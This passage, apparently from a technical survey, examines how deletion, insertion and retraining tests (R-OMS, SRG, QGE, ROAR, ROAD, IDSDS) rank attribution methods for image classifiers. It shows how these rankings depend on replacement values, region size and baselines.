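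In a deep network, the effect of a replacement value also depends on the shape of the area it fills. Wang and Wang deleted pixels from ImageNet photographs in the order given by Grad-CAM, whose coarse maps highlight solid blobs. A random order lowered the output faster at first than Grad-CAM's order did, whether they filled the pixels with zeros or noise.

Isolated wrong pixels may disturb the network more than a solid patch does. In one test of this, deleting the 15,000 to 30,000 pixels that Grad-CAM ranked highest, out of about 50,000, in random order lowered the output faster than either Grad-CAM's own order or a fully random one. Both the location of the pixels and their scattering must therefore have contributed.

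Some baselines, such as a single image of uniform noise, produce more speckled maps than others. When baselines are compared, a test that deletes single pixels may favour the speckled maps for reasons unrelated to faithfulness. Deleting larger regions reduces the problem, but then the tester has to choose the region size as well as the replacement value.

### Forty versions of the same test

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, varied these choices together. They divided each photograph into 25, 100, 500 or 5,000 regions and filled the deleted regions in five ways:

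- the average colour of the dataset
- the matching region of a random training image
- a single colour taken from the photograph itself
- simple inpainting, which extends the surrounding pixels into the gap
- inpainting with a diffusion model, an image generator that draws plausible content

The experiment used two versions of ResNet-50 that were trained differently, which makes 4 × 5 × 2 = 40 set-ups. It ranked six attribution methods and a random order on 100 ImageNet photographs in each set-up.

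Across the 40 set-ups, deleting the most influential regions first produced 17 different rankings, and deleting the least influential first produced 23. The second order is equivalent to an insertion test with the same replacement value. Three of the methods show how large the changes were. One is layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output back through the network and divides it among the units of each layer.

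| Replacement | Most influential first | Least influential first |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | IG, LRP, gradient | LRP, gradient, IG |
| Diffusion inpainting | LRP, gradient, IG | IG, LRP, gradient |

IG ranks either first or last of the three methods in every column, so a paper that reports only one set-up could accurately present it as the best or the worst.

Blücher and colleagues looked for a number that would predict which set-ups agree. Their R-OMS score (for "reference-out-of-model-scope") is the average probability of the original class as the test deletes regions in random order:

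$$\text{R-OMS} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\text{AUC}(\pi)\big]$$

Here π is a random order and AUC is the area under its deletion curve, so R-OMS is the score of the random-order control. It is high if the network still classifies the photograph as a goldfinch with random parts removed. Tracking the original class matters because missingness bias can make a network confidently predict "crossword puzzle" from black squares. Such a network would look reliable by its top probability alone, but its R-OMS would be low.

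They changed one design choice at a time and recorded how much R-OMS varied:

| Design choice | Variation in R-OMS |
|---|---|
| Replacement method | 0.188 |
| Number of regions | 0.074 |
| Network | 0.055 |
| Shape of regions | 0.037 |

The replacement method affects the R-OMS score most, but the number of regions predicts the ranking of attribution methods about as well as the replacement method does. In tests that delete the most influential regions first, each had a correlation of 0.57 with how closely a set-up's ranking matched the most common one, while R-OMS had a correlation of 0.79. In tests that delete the least influential regions first, the correlation for R-OMS was lower, at 0.45.

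The choices also interact. One of the two ResNet-50 networks was trained on heavily altered photographs and, unlike the other, often stayed confident in the right class when a constant colour covered large parts of the image. Constant colours and patches from training images worked better with large regions, while inpainting worked better with small ones, which are easier to fill convincingly. Patches from training images gave low scores because they did not fit the rest of the image, even though each patch came from a real photograph. When R-OMS was low, a random order often beat established methods, as it beat Grad-CAM in Wang and Wang's experiment.

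### Combining the two deletion orders

The two deletion orders fail to separate good methods from bad ones under opposite conditions. Suppose R-OMS is 0.1, so a random order already destroys the prediction almost at once. Deleting the most influential regions first can improve on that by at most 0.1, even with a perfect map, while deleting the least influential first can gain up to 0.9. When R-OMS is 0.9, these limits are reversed. Blücher and colleagues also found that the differences between methods grew with R-OMS when deletion started with the most influential regions (a correlation of 0.88) and shrank with it when deletion started with the least influential (−0.92).

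They therefore add the two gains. If MIF is the area when the most influential regions go first and LIF is the area when the least influential go first, the symmetric relevance gain is

$$\text{SRG} = (\text{R-OMS} - \text{MIF}) + (\text{LIF} - \text{R-OMS}) = \text{LIF} - \text{MIF}$$

The random-order score cancels out, so SRG equals the DiffID score averaged over all fractions of deleted pixels, although the two papers derive it by different arguments.

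With SRG, the 40 set-ups gave only 7 different rankings, and these differed only in the order of neighbouring methods near the bottom. The scores also varied less across the set-ups. The variance of LRP's score was 0.0005 for SRG, compared with 0.0110 for the first gain and 0.0128 for the second. Blücher and colleagues conclude that SRG resolves the disagreement, so a tester can use an inpainting method that needs little compute instead of a diffusion model.

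### Why the insertion test looks stable

Picard and colleagues tested a wider range of replacement values. They used 11, including a few that nobody would think of as blank:

- zeros, a random colour, the dataset's average or median colour, and the photograph's own average colour
- uniform noise and Gaussian noise
- the deleted pixels shuffled across the whole image or within a small area
- the image with either the strengths or the positions of its wave-like components scrambled

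For ResNet50, the deletion rankings of more than 15 attribution methods varied greatly with the replacement value, while the insertion rankings changed much less. Picard and colleagues argue that the insertion test's stability, which seems to recommend it, comes from a fault. They measured how unusual each altered image was for the network by comparing the network's internal representation of it with that of the closest training image. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from out-of-distribution images. Most of the deletion score came from a few early steps, when the image still resembled a photograph.

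One proposed explanation is that an insertion test starts from an image with every pixel replaced, so the best score goes to the method that makes the image resemble the training data again in the fewest steps. The same methods may do this well whatever the replacement value. If so, the test mainly measures how the network handles images unlike its training data.

The results for a vision transformer fit this explanation. With nine replacement values and 6,000 explanations, its deletion rankings were as unstable as ResNet50's, but its insertion rankings were less stable. Transformers handle missing regions better, so moving away from an unnatural image may matter less for them. Picard and colleagues themselves attribute the difference to the network's architecture and training.

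### Removing information without making strange images

Picard and colleagues want a replacement value to remove the information in the deleted region, which they measure by how far the network's logits fall, while keeping the image in distribution. None of the existing values did both. Those that removed more information also pushed the image further out of distribution. When they replaced entire photographs, ResNet50 still predicted a class confidently for most of the replacement values, so the replaced images still contained evidence for a class.

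Because of this trade-off, testers also can't choose a replacement value simply by maximising R-OMS, although it describes a set-up well. Blücher and colleagues take a high remaining probability for the original class as a sign that the altered images are reliable, but by Picard and colleagues' first requirement, much the same result means the deletion failed. A "replacement" that left every pixel unchanged would remove nothing, yet it would keep every image in distribution and get the highest R-OMS of all.

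### The argument over inpainting

Diffusion inpainting had the highest R-OMS of the five replacement methods. The network may have performed well on the inpainted images because they looked natural, or because the generator restored the evidence that deletion was supposed to remove.

One result from Blücher and colleagues supports the first reading. A vision transformer can drop patches entirely, without filling them in. Dropping patches gave almost the same R-OMS as diffusion inpainting, and the transformer's internal features for the remaining patches were also similar. So for random deletions from ordinary photographs, the generator seems to add little information that the network couldn't already get from the remaining patches.

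However, the deletion test removes regions in the order the attribution map ranks them, not at random. Picard and colleagues describe a network that recognises a husky by the snow around it. A faithful map ranks the snow first, so the test deletes the snow. The generator then fills the gap with more snow, because the rest of the picture shows a husky outdoors in winter. The network's output hardly falls, so the faithful map scores badly. An unfaithful map that ranks the dog first does no worse, since the generator may replace the dog with snow too, giving the network even more of what it relies on. A better generator more reliably restores any background that can be predicted from the rest of the picture.

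One example compares two deletions of the same photograph, one scattered at random and one following a clear structure. An image generator turned both into pictures with the same content, so the two attribution maps would get similar deletion scores.

*A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) argues the opposite. To avoid images that the network has never learned to handle, it uses the image generator Stable Diffusion to fill the deleted region with content for the class the classifier ranks second. The test then measures the change towards that class rather than towards an arbitrary one, which makes it contrastive, like the apple-and-orange baselines. For a husky-or-wolf classifier that relies on snow, the generator might replace the snow with a different background, but it could also draw a wolf in the same snow.

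The procedure deletes patches of 16 by 16 pixels because the generator handles isolated pixels badly, and it stops at 50% of the image because beyond that the generator often adds a second object. The generator also fails to draw some ImageNet classes, especially narrowly defined ones, so the test uses only photographs where the generator can draw the classifier's second-ranked class.

Inpainting is useful for testing whether a network relies on an object that can't be predicted from its surroundings. But it is a bad choice for finding shortcuts in the background, which is one of the main reasons to use attribution methods.

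### A replacement image made for one network

Picard and colleagues conclude from the husky example that the replacement should not depend on the photograph. They also argue that it should depend on the network, because a patch that looks blank to people may contain evidence for a class. They adapt feature visualisation, which normally creates an image that activates some part of a network as strongly as possible, to search for an image that makes every activation in the second-to-last layer zero. The final layer's output then depends only on its biases.

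An image can be described by the strengths r and positions φ of its wave-like components. The search keeps the strengths at their average over the dataset, so that the image has roughly natural statistics, and changes only the positions:

$$\varphi^* = \arg\min_{\varphi} \left\lVert f_\ell\big(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi})\big) \right\rVert^2$$

Here 𝓕⁻¹ turns the components back into an image, and f_ℓ is the network up to its second-to-last layer. The test then fills the deleted regions with pixels from this image. These replacement images differed greatly between nine ImageNet networks, which supports the claim that no single picture is blank for all of them. This replacement offers a better trade-off between Picard and colleagues' two measures than the others do.

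Both measures partly favour the image found by the search by design, though. The search drives the activations towards zero, which also holds down the logits, and an image with zero activations can't be very far from a training image whose activations are small. Only the complete image produces zero activations. A few patches of it inside a photograph of a goldfinch could still create edges and textures that the network responds to. Picard and colleagues acknowledge that the search may not find the best image. A better trade-off also doesn't show that the image ranks attribution methods more accurately. Testing that would require a case where the right ranking is known.

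Using a different replacement image for each network also makes their scores harder to compare, because a difference could come from the images.

### Does SRG restore agreement?

Picard and colleagues also applied SRG to their ResNet50 results, with 10 replacement values and 12 attribution methods. They found it as unstable as the separate deletion and insertion tests, which contradicts Blücher and colleagues. They think the earlier study got a different result because all of its replacements removed too little information.

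This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Blücher and colleagues included patches from training images, which made the network's confidence fall steeply. The number of methods may also matter, since six methods have 720 possible rankings and 12 have about 479 million, so a few near-ties can produce many more distinct rankings in the larger study. A fair comparison would run the same methods in both sets of tests and check whether the top methods change places or whether only methods with almost equal scores do.

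The linear example suggests a more basic reason. For the order that puts x₁ first, the total outputs are as follows:

| Replacement values | Most influential first | Least influential first | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 7 + 3 + 0 = 10 | 7 + 4 + 0 = 11 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 7 + 7 + 4 = 18 | 7 + 4 + 4 = 15 | −3 |

The difference between the two curves, which gives SRG when averaged, still changes sign with the replacement value. SRG cancels the score of a random order, so it removes the distortion from replacements that damage every image quickly or slowly. But each feature's contribution still depends on the distance between its actual value and the replacement, and subtracting one curve from the other can't remove that dependence. Both findings can therefore be right. SRG makes rankings much more consistent when set-ups differ mainly in how fast they destroy the image, and it helps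 less when they change different features.

A related proposal appeared at the AAAI conference in 2025. Eiras-Franco, Hedström and Höhne, in *Evaluate with the Inverse*, begin with a different problem, which is that a raw score doesn't tell users whether a map is better than most alternatives. The usual remedy is to subtract the score of a random order, but a single random order can be lucky or unlucky. They subtract the score of the map's own ranking in reverse:

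$$\text{QGE}(e) = q(e) - q(e^{\text{inv}})$$

Here q is any measure of quality, e is the attribution map, and e^inv is the same map with the ranking of its features reversed, so the feature with the lowest score gets the highest. A positive value suggests that the map is better than average.

They checked this on two small tables where they could score every possible order of the features, 3,628,800 for one and 362,880 for the other. On the larger set, QGE ranked 85% of pairs of orders the same way as the raw score. The random comparison needed more than six random orders per map to do as well. QGE's advantage was smaller for single pixels than for larger regions. With ResNet50 on ImageNet, it improved Kendall's tau over one random order by 0.150 for regions of 32 by 32 pixels and by 0.019 for single pixels. A separate check tested whether a measure ignores tiny disturbances but reacts to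 serious ones. In that check, the deletion test's reliability on ImageNet rose from 0.634 to 0.849, where 1 is ideal.

QGE works with various measures, but when q is the area under a deletion or insertion curve, it equals SRG and so has the same values of 1 and −3 in the linear example. Eiras-Franco and colleagues repeated their test with networks that had learned from inputs masked with zeros or averages, and QGE kept its advantage. QGE therefore follows the raw score well in each set-up, but the raw scores can still conflict between set-ups. A tester can also preserve the raw ranking on one photograph with less computation by using the same random order for every map, because the subtraction then takes the same amount from each score.

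Neither SRG nor QGE removes the dependence on the replacement value if the two halves of the test use different values. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, follow the standard practice of deleting with zeros and inserting over a blurred copy of the input. The scores for a random order then no longer cancel. If a random order averages 0.5 with blur and 0.2 with zeros, its difference is 0.3, even though it contains no information about the network.

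Møller and colleagues' method, Ra-NEM, takes matching further by training a second network to produce maps that score well on the insertion curve. This network learns the insertion order that suits the replacement value used in training. Møller and colleagues report that the maps also do well on other measures, which is better evidence for the method than a high score on the curve it optimises.

### Matched and mismatched tests

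Blücher and colleagues measured how much matching is worth in a real network. They computed Shapley values for ResNet-50 with four ways of filling in absent regions and tested each with the same four replacement methods. The table shows the change in SRG, in thousandths, compared with Shapley values that match the test:

| Test's replacement | Average colour | Training images | Colour from the photograph | Simple inpainting |
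|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average colour | 0 | −1.0 | −10.6 | −43.5 |
| Training images | −65.2 | 0 | −60.9 | −72.4 |
| Colour from the photograph | −6.6 | +1.5 | 0 | −35.8 |
| Simple inpainting | −70.1 | −47.6 | −62.1 | 0 |

The matched Shapley version scored highest in three of the four tests and slightly below the best in the other. Blücher and colleagues find the result reassuring, because in the test with simple inpainting even the worst Shapley version scored 0.40, against 0.35 for LRP, the best of the other methods. But a mismatch can lower a score by 0.07, and many methods' scores differ by less than that. LRP scored only 0.02 higher than PredDiff, which removes one region at a time and used the same inpainting as the test. IG scored 0.23 with its default baseline of zero, and Blücher and colleagues note that they didn't try other baselines.

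Whether this advantage is unfair depends on what the map is meant to show. A map with a black baseline shows what distinguishes a photograph from a black image, and replacing pixels with black tests that directly. Any other replacement tests something the map was not meant to show. Shanklin and colleagues hold that an explanation's purpose must justify such choices, and they apply this view to American lenders, who must tell refused applicants the principal reasons for the refusal. They examined one bank's proposed procedure for selecting those reasons with single-baseline Shapley values, and found that the legal setting justifies some of the procedure's choices and leaves others open. If a lender explains a refusal by comparing the applicant with accepted ones, for instance, the deletion test should also use accepted applicants' values as replacements.

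When a deletion test uses a method's own baseline as the replacement value, it can show how well the method computes its comparison with that baseline, but it can't show that the baseline was a good choice. Each baseline tends to score best on the test that matches it. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter et al., 2026) treats deletion and insertion scores as complementary evidence of what a model relies on, because they depend on the replacement values, the regions and the order of deletion.

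A fairer way to compare baselines is to test each one with several replacement values and ignore the results where the two match, which are the zeros in the table above. Shapley values based on training images then come first among the mismatched versions in all three remaining tests. They lose about 0.016 on average, compared with 0.045 to 0.051 for the others. This agrees with the results on the handwritten digits, where expected gradients were also steady. The evidence comes from only one network, with 25 regions per photograph, but it favours the training distribution without relying on a test that shares its reference values.

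## Tests on retrained models and on data with known answers

In an ordinary deletion test, the network's output may fall because the deletion removed information, or only because the altered image is out-of-distribution. Some researchers address this problem by training the network on images with deletions. Others create data where they know the correct attributions in advance.

### Remove and retrain

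Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, introduced ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". It grades an attribution method in four steps:

1. Train a network and compute an attribution map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-scoring pixels (10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of them) with the dataset's average colour.
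3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure the new network's accuracy on the altered test images.

The lower the retrained network's accuracy, the better the attribution method. This network has learned from pictures full of average-coloured gaps, so such pictures are no longer out-of-distribution for it.

ResNet-50 is 76.68% accurate on intact ImageNet photographs. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels, its accuracy dropped to 0.5%, but networks retrained on such photographs reached 63.53%. Most of the drop without retraining therefore occurred because the altered photographs were unlike those the network was trained on.

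"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Neural Networks" also tests ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carry information about the label. Deleting the 12 useless features first, the worst possible order, still made accuracy fall quickly when the model was not retrained, as if the order were a good one. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until all 12 were gone.

On real photographs, IG with a black baseline, the plain gradient and guided backpropagation all did worse than a random order. This was true on ImageNet and on two smaller datasets, of birds and of food, at every share of deleted pixels. Two methods that combine 15 noisy maps, one by averaging their squares and the other by taking their variance, did far better than random. Squaring a single map raised it slightly above random, which suggests that the minus signs contributed to the poor results.

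ROAR takes a great deal of computation. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 ways of scoring pixels on three datasets, at five levels of deletion, with the top pixels either removed or kept. That made 540 altered datasets, and they trained five networks on each, or 2,700 in all. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compares eight methods with three repeats, which took 120 trainings, and uses the small photographs of CIFAR-10 because ImageNet would have required too much computation. Testing seven baselines with the five levels and five repeats that Hooker and colleagues used would take 175 trainings per dataset. Computing the maps takes further work, since expected gradients with 500 samples needs about 640 million gradients for ImageNet's training images alone.

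### When a correct attribution looks wrong

Retraining also creates a problem, because the new network can learn to use features that the old one ignored. Suppose three yes/no features help to predict a yes/no label, and both labels are equally common. Feature A matches the label 90% of the time, and B is a copy of A. Feature C matches the label 70% of the time, independently of A's mistakes. The network being explained uses A and, to a lesser extent, C, but not B. The table gives the best accuracy a retrained network could reach.

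| Order of deletion | Intact | 1 deleted | 2 deleted | 3 deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, C, B (correct for this network) | 90% | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| A, B, C (credits the unused copy) | 90% | 90% | 70% | 50% |

The wrong order gets the better ROAR score because, with the correct order, the retrained network relies on B instead and loses no accuracy until B is removed too.

Hooker and colleagues recognise that redundant features can hide a good ranking. They recommend testing several levels of deletion, because a sudden fall in accuracy shows that the last copy of a feature has been deleted. But in this example accuracy falls later when features are deleted in the correct order, which counts against that order. They also treat a fall in accuracy as a good sign that the deleted features mattered to the original network. Here accuracy falls to 70% when B is deleted, although the original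 network never used B.

This matters for photographs, where neighbouring pixels are often near-copies of each other. In Chen and colleagues' terms, ROAR gives higher scores to attributions that are true to the data. Shih and colleagues similarly observe that ROAR mostly indicates how well a method finds the key features of a dataset. They still used it to compare baselines, training a classifier for each pair of classes. Baselines from the other class, whether made by their GAN or taken from the nearest training example, scored better than zero baselines and expected gradients. This is good evidence that such baselines find what separates two classes in the data, but weaker evidence about what a particular classifier uses.

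### Pixels with negative scores

Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, give another reason why IG ranked below random. ROAR deletes the pixels with the highest scores first, so pixels with negative scores remain, and these can carry a lot of information.

Suppose grey fur is visible in 70 of 100 wolf photographs and 30 of 100 husky photographs. In the wolf photographs, it supports the label "wolf", so it gets a high score and is deleted. In the husky photographs, it counts against the label "husky", so it gets a negative score and stays. Before the deletions, 30% of the photographs with visible grey fur showed a husky. Afterwards, all of them do, which gives the retrained network a better clue than the original data contained.

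When attributions explain a probability, even parts of the animal can get negative scores. For example, a patch of fur that raises the husky logit by 1 and the wolf logit by 2 supports both classes. But if these are the only two classes and each starts at 50%, the patch lowers the probability of "husky" to 27%.

Cai and colleagues suggest ranking pixels by the absolute size of their scores, or keeping the top pixels and deleting the rest. They also replace full retraining with fine-tuning, which continues training the original network. Their fastest version adjusts only the final layer, on a tenth of the data for a tenth of the usual training time, which makes it 100 times faster. On three small image datasets, IG did better than the plain gradient and SmoothGrad in every version that kept the top pixels, although all three methods had done worse than random under ROAR.

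Cai and colleagues take IG's success as a sign that their tests work, because in theory IG should win. This is circular if the tests are then used as evidence about IG. They also filled the deleted pixels with IG's own baseline, which gives IG an advantage that retraining does not remove. When the test keeps only the top 10% of pixels, IG's 10% includes no pixels that the filling would have left unchanged anyway.

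IG did no better than random on one large network, a vision transformer called SwinT. Cai and colleagues suspect that the cause is either a long saturated stretch on the path or the use of a straight path. Their example is f = (x₁ − x₂)² at (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), both features get zero although the function depends on both. They recommend averaging over several paths. However, the output is zero at both the baseline and the input, so the attributions must sum to zero, and Shapley values from the same baseline are also zero for both features. With a baseline of (1, 0), x₂ would get −1, so changing the baseline might also help.

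### Clues in the shape of the gap

A retrained network can also learn from the positions of the deleted pixels, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) had already pointed out. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) measured this effect by training a network to name the class from the masks alone, which are black-and-white images showing which pixels the test had deleted. On CIFAR-10, the network reached almost 80% accuracy with the masks from one attribution method, compared with about 85% for a network trained on the full photographs.

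They separate the two sources of information with an identity. C is the class, M is the mask, x′ is the picture after deletion and filling, and I is mutual information, the amount that one thing reveals about another:

$$I(x'; C) = I(x'; C \mid M) + I(M; C) - I(M; C \mid x')$$

The left side of the equation determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The right side combines the information in the remaining pixels, the information in the mask, and a correction for any information the mask would still add once the picture is known.

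Rong and colleagues illustrate the problem with a task in which the class is whether an object is on the left or the right of the picture. A perfect attribution map marks the object, and the test paints over the object with a flat colour. The remaining pixels are plain background, so they carry 0 bits about the class. The mask carries 1 bit, since its position shows which side the object was on. The correction is 0, because the flat colour makes the mask's position visible. The total is 1 bit, which is enough for 100% accuracy, so ROAR would give the perfect map the worst possible score.

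Their method, ROAD ("remove and debias"), makes the gaps hard to find. It sets each deleted pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each of the four that share a side and 1/12 for each of the four diagonal ones. Where neighbours are missing too, ROAD solves a set of linear equations to find all the missing values together. It then adds a little random noise to hide the regularity of the filled-in values.

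With this filling, the results became much more consistent. For eight attribution methods, the table shows the rank correlation between pairs of test versions:

| Versions compared | Constant colour | ROAD's filling |
|---|---|---|
| Most and least important first, both with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| With and without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

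Rong and colleagues dropped retraining because it now hardly changed the ranking, which cut the time to evaluate one method from 3,903 seconds to 33. Without retraining, the procedure is an ordinary deletion test with a carefully chosen replacement value. It therefore shares the weakness of inpainting, since the replacement can restore any background that the surrounding pixels predict.

### Blurry maps score better

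Neither ROAR nor ROAD is neutral about the shape of a map. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, deleted pixels from photographs of 200 bird species, either scattered at random or in one randomly placed rectangle. Both choices ignore the network completely. After retraining, the accuracies were:

| Share deleted | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
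| Scattered pixels | 75.6% | 72.7% | 71.0% | 67.7% | 62.0% |
| One rectangle | 65.9% | 43.8% | 28.2% | 17.1% | 5.3% |

ROAR removes the pixels that an attribution method ranks highest, retrains the network, and scores the method by how much accuracy falls. A random rectangle scores very well on this test because a large one can cover the whole object, such as a bird. Removing scattered pixels lowers accuracy less, because the network can learn during retraining to classify images with such gaps.

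Song and colleagues then blurred the attribution maps from several methods before running the tests. Blurring improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81. They point out that processing a map without using the network can't add information about the network, so a better score doesn't necessarily mean a more informative map.

Blurring adds no information, but it might still make a noisy map a better guide to which regions the network uses, just as the average of ten noisy thermometer readings is a better estimate than any single reading. The random rectangle is therefore stronger evidence, since it contains no signal to recover.

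ROAR's bias is the opposite of the one in tests without retraining, where scattered deletions did extra damage. Using a single image of uniform noise as the baseline leaves specks in the map, which may help that baseline in an ordinary deletion test and hurt it under ROAR. Song and colleagues recommend reporting the smoothness of the maps alongside the scores.

### One random patch at a time

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, found a way to familiarise the network with gaps without letting the gaps give away the class. Their test works as follows:

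1. Divide every picture into a grid of 16 patches.
2. Fine-tune the network on the training images, with one random patch blanked out in half of them.
3. Blank out each patch of a test image in turn, and record how far the logit of the correct class drops.
4. Add up the attributions inside each patch.
5. Compute the rank correlation between the 16 drops and the 16 sums.

The average over all test images is the in-domain single-deletion score, or IDSDS:

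$$\text{IDSDS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} r\Big(\big\langle A_{n,m} \big\rangle_m,\ \big\langle f(x_n) - f(x_n^{(m)}) \big\rangle_m\Big)$$

Here A is the sum of the attributions in patch m of image n, x⁽ᵐ⁾ is the image without that patch, and r is Spearman's rank correlation. Suppose an image has four patches, with drops of 5, 2, 1 and −1 and sums of 3, 4, 1 and 0. The rankings differ only in the order of the top two patches, so the correlation is 0.8.

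Hesse and colleagues blank out a patch in half of the training images because the test compares each altered image with an intact one, and so uses both kinds equally often. The patch's position is random, so it gives no information about the class. The fine-tuning doesn't involve any attribution method, so the same network can be used to evaluate all of them. Fine-tuning a ResNet-50 took about seven hours.

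They scored 23 methods on ImageNet. The best of those that work on any network was IG with a uniform-noise baseline, at 0.255. Grad-CAM scored 0.236, IG with zeros 0.196 and gradient-times-input 0.070. For both IG and RISE they compared zeros with uniform noise, and they repeated the comparison with two older tests:

| Test on ImageNet | IG, zeros | IG, uniform | RISE, zeros | RISE, uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
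| IDSDS | 0.196 | 0.255 | 0.131 | 0.065 |
| Single patches, no fine-tuning | 0.208 | 0.261 | 0.192 | 0.119 |
| Step-by-step deletion, no fine-tuning | 0.162 | 0.198 | 0.480 | 0.412 |

Higher is better in every row. IG did better with uniform noise than with the zero baseline in all three tests, even though all three fill the gaps with zeros, which should have favoured the zero baseline. (With ImageNet's usual preprocessing, zero is an average colour, not black.) Uniform noise therefore deserves to be taken seriously as a baseline, and it also did well in the deletion tests on Inception V4.

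RISE did better with zeros each time. Hesse and colleagues don't explain why. The network was fine-tuned only on pictures with single gaps, which prepares it for the test's pictures but not for those that attribution methods create. RISE hides much of the picture at once, and covering half a photograph with coloured noise may disrupt the network's output more than covering half with a flat colour.

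Taking absolute values of the scores had the opposite effect here from its effect in ROAR. It lowered IG's IDSDS from 0.196 to 0.111 with zeros and from 0.255 to 0.125 with uniform noise. This is expected, because the test distinguishes patches that raise the logit from patches that lower it.

To check whether the replacement value matters, Hesse and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning and testing twice, filling the gaps first with random noise and then with a blurred copy of the image. The resulting rankings of the methods had correlations of 0.99 and 0.96 with the original ranking, making them far steadier than rankings from ordinary deletion tests. One likely reason is that a whole patch of a photograph seldom matches any replacement value, as a single pixel easily can. But rankings can correlate this closely and still differ in a way that matters for choosing a baseline. The two versions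 of IG stand first and fifth among the 19 methods, and if they changed places, the correlation would still be 0.97.

### What the patches miss

IDSDS can't measure whether a map is right within a patch, and each patch covers a sixteenth of the picture. A finer grid is possible, and the rankings with 16 and 64 patches had a correlation of 0.90. With 64 patches, however, most methods scored between 0 and 0.06, which makes them hard to distinguish.

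Deleting one patch at a time also misses the combined effect of two patches. If a photograph shows two goldfinches, removing either one may hardly change the logit, so both patches look unimportant. Occlusion has the same limitation, and with the same grid and replacement value it would score a perfect 1, because its attributions are the drops in the logit themselves. A low IDSDS therefore means that a method disagrees with occlusion, which is not always a fault. Hesse and colleagues accept this limit because, they argue, every explanation simplifies the network and there is no single correct way to simplify it. Their highest score, 0.797, was for BagNet, a network designed to combine evidence from small regions, for which single deletions should miss little.

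Fine-tuning also means that the attribution methods are tested on a slightly different network from the original. It changed ResNet-50's probability for the correct class by 0.049 on average, compared with a difference of 0.133 between ResNet-50 and another network, VGG-16. ResNet-50's accuracy on intact photographs rose slightly, from 76.12% to 76.92%. Someone who hasn't deployed a network yet could deploy the fine-tuned one, but anyone explaining a network already in use has to assume that the methods would rank the same way on it. Fine-tuning can change which method ranks first, since Grad-CAM led the single-patch test without fine-tuning, with a score of 0.342, but not with it.

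### Known answers depend on the baseline

If a researcher writes down the function to be explained, the correct attributions follow from the formula, without deletions or retraining. Such benchmarks are attractive for comparing methods, but they can't determine which baseline to use by themselves.

*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* describes a benchmark that Mamalakis and colleagues built from functions that are a sum of one term per feature. For example, if f = x₁² + x₂ and the input is (3, 1), the features contribute 9 and 1 relative to a baseline of (0, 0), but 5 and 1 relative to a baseline of (2, 0). IG computes both pairs exactly, so a benchmark that counts only the first pair as correct would fail IG for using a different baseline.

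In "Carefully choose the baseline", Mamalakis and colleagues argue that the need for a baseline comes from the attribution task, not from the complexity of the model. Even a linear model has no correct attributions until someone chooses a baseline. Experts who judge a map by what they know of the science also need to take the baseline into account. With a zero baseline, the map for the paper's climate network highlights the tropics, and a climatologist who expected it to highlight the regions of recent warming would wrongly reject it.

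### A forecaster with known physics

The Lorenz-63 system, whose states trace out the butterfly mentioned earlier, provides a harder test because its variables interact:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 10(y - x), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = x(28 - z) - y, \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = xy - \tfrac{8}{3}z$$

*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* describes a small network that forecasts the three variables a short time ahead and accounts for 99.99% of their variation. The equations also give the true slopes, which measure how much each forecast variable would change if a starting variable changed slightly. The researchers put these slopes, instead of the network's, into the formulas for the plain gradient, gradient-times-input and IG to calculate what each method would return for a perfect forecaster.

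They then compared seven methods on the network with these three references. Methods that weight the gradient by the input, and methods with an explicit baseline such as IG and SHAP, agreed closely with their own kind of reference. The sizes of the attributions correlated at 0.86 to 0.99, leaving out one variant of LRP, but at only 0.19 to 0.33 with the other kind of reference. A tester who took the gradient-times-input reference as the truth would conclude that IG had failed, even though it was accurate for the different quantity it measures. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the baseline, because the references also differ in how they use the slopes.

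The network's attributions tended to differ most from the references in the wings of the butterfly, where its forecasts were most accurate. Small errors hardly grow there, so a network can learn the wrong slopes and still forecast well. Near the centre, where small differences determine which wing comes next, the forecasts were worse but the attributions matched the physics more closely.

### Did the network learn the rule?

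Those results illustrate the main objection to benchmarks with known answers, which is that a network need not learn the rule that produced the data. If IG gives different attributions for the network and for the equations, IG's attributions may correctly reflect slopes that the network learned wrong. High accuracy doesn't rule this out, as 99.99% was not enough here. Likewise, for the copied features A and B, a network that relies on A and one that relies on B are equally accurate but need different attributions.

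One way to ensure that the model follows the known rule is to test attribution methods on a function written by hand. Once the baseline is fixed, the correct attributions are beyond dispute, but a short formula may lack the saturation and noise that make deep networks hard to explain.

Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, instead try to ensure that the network can only learn to answer from the relevant objects. Their benchmark has 10,000 computer-generated pictures of three to ten solid shapes on a plain grey floor, with about 140,000 questions, such as what colour a certain object is. A mask for each question marks the pixels of the objects that matter. The shapes are placed at random and often overlap, so the floor offers few clues to the answer. Different questions about the same picture also have different targets,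 so a map that always highlights every object will do badly.

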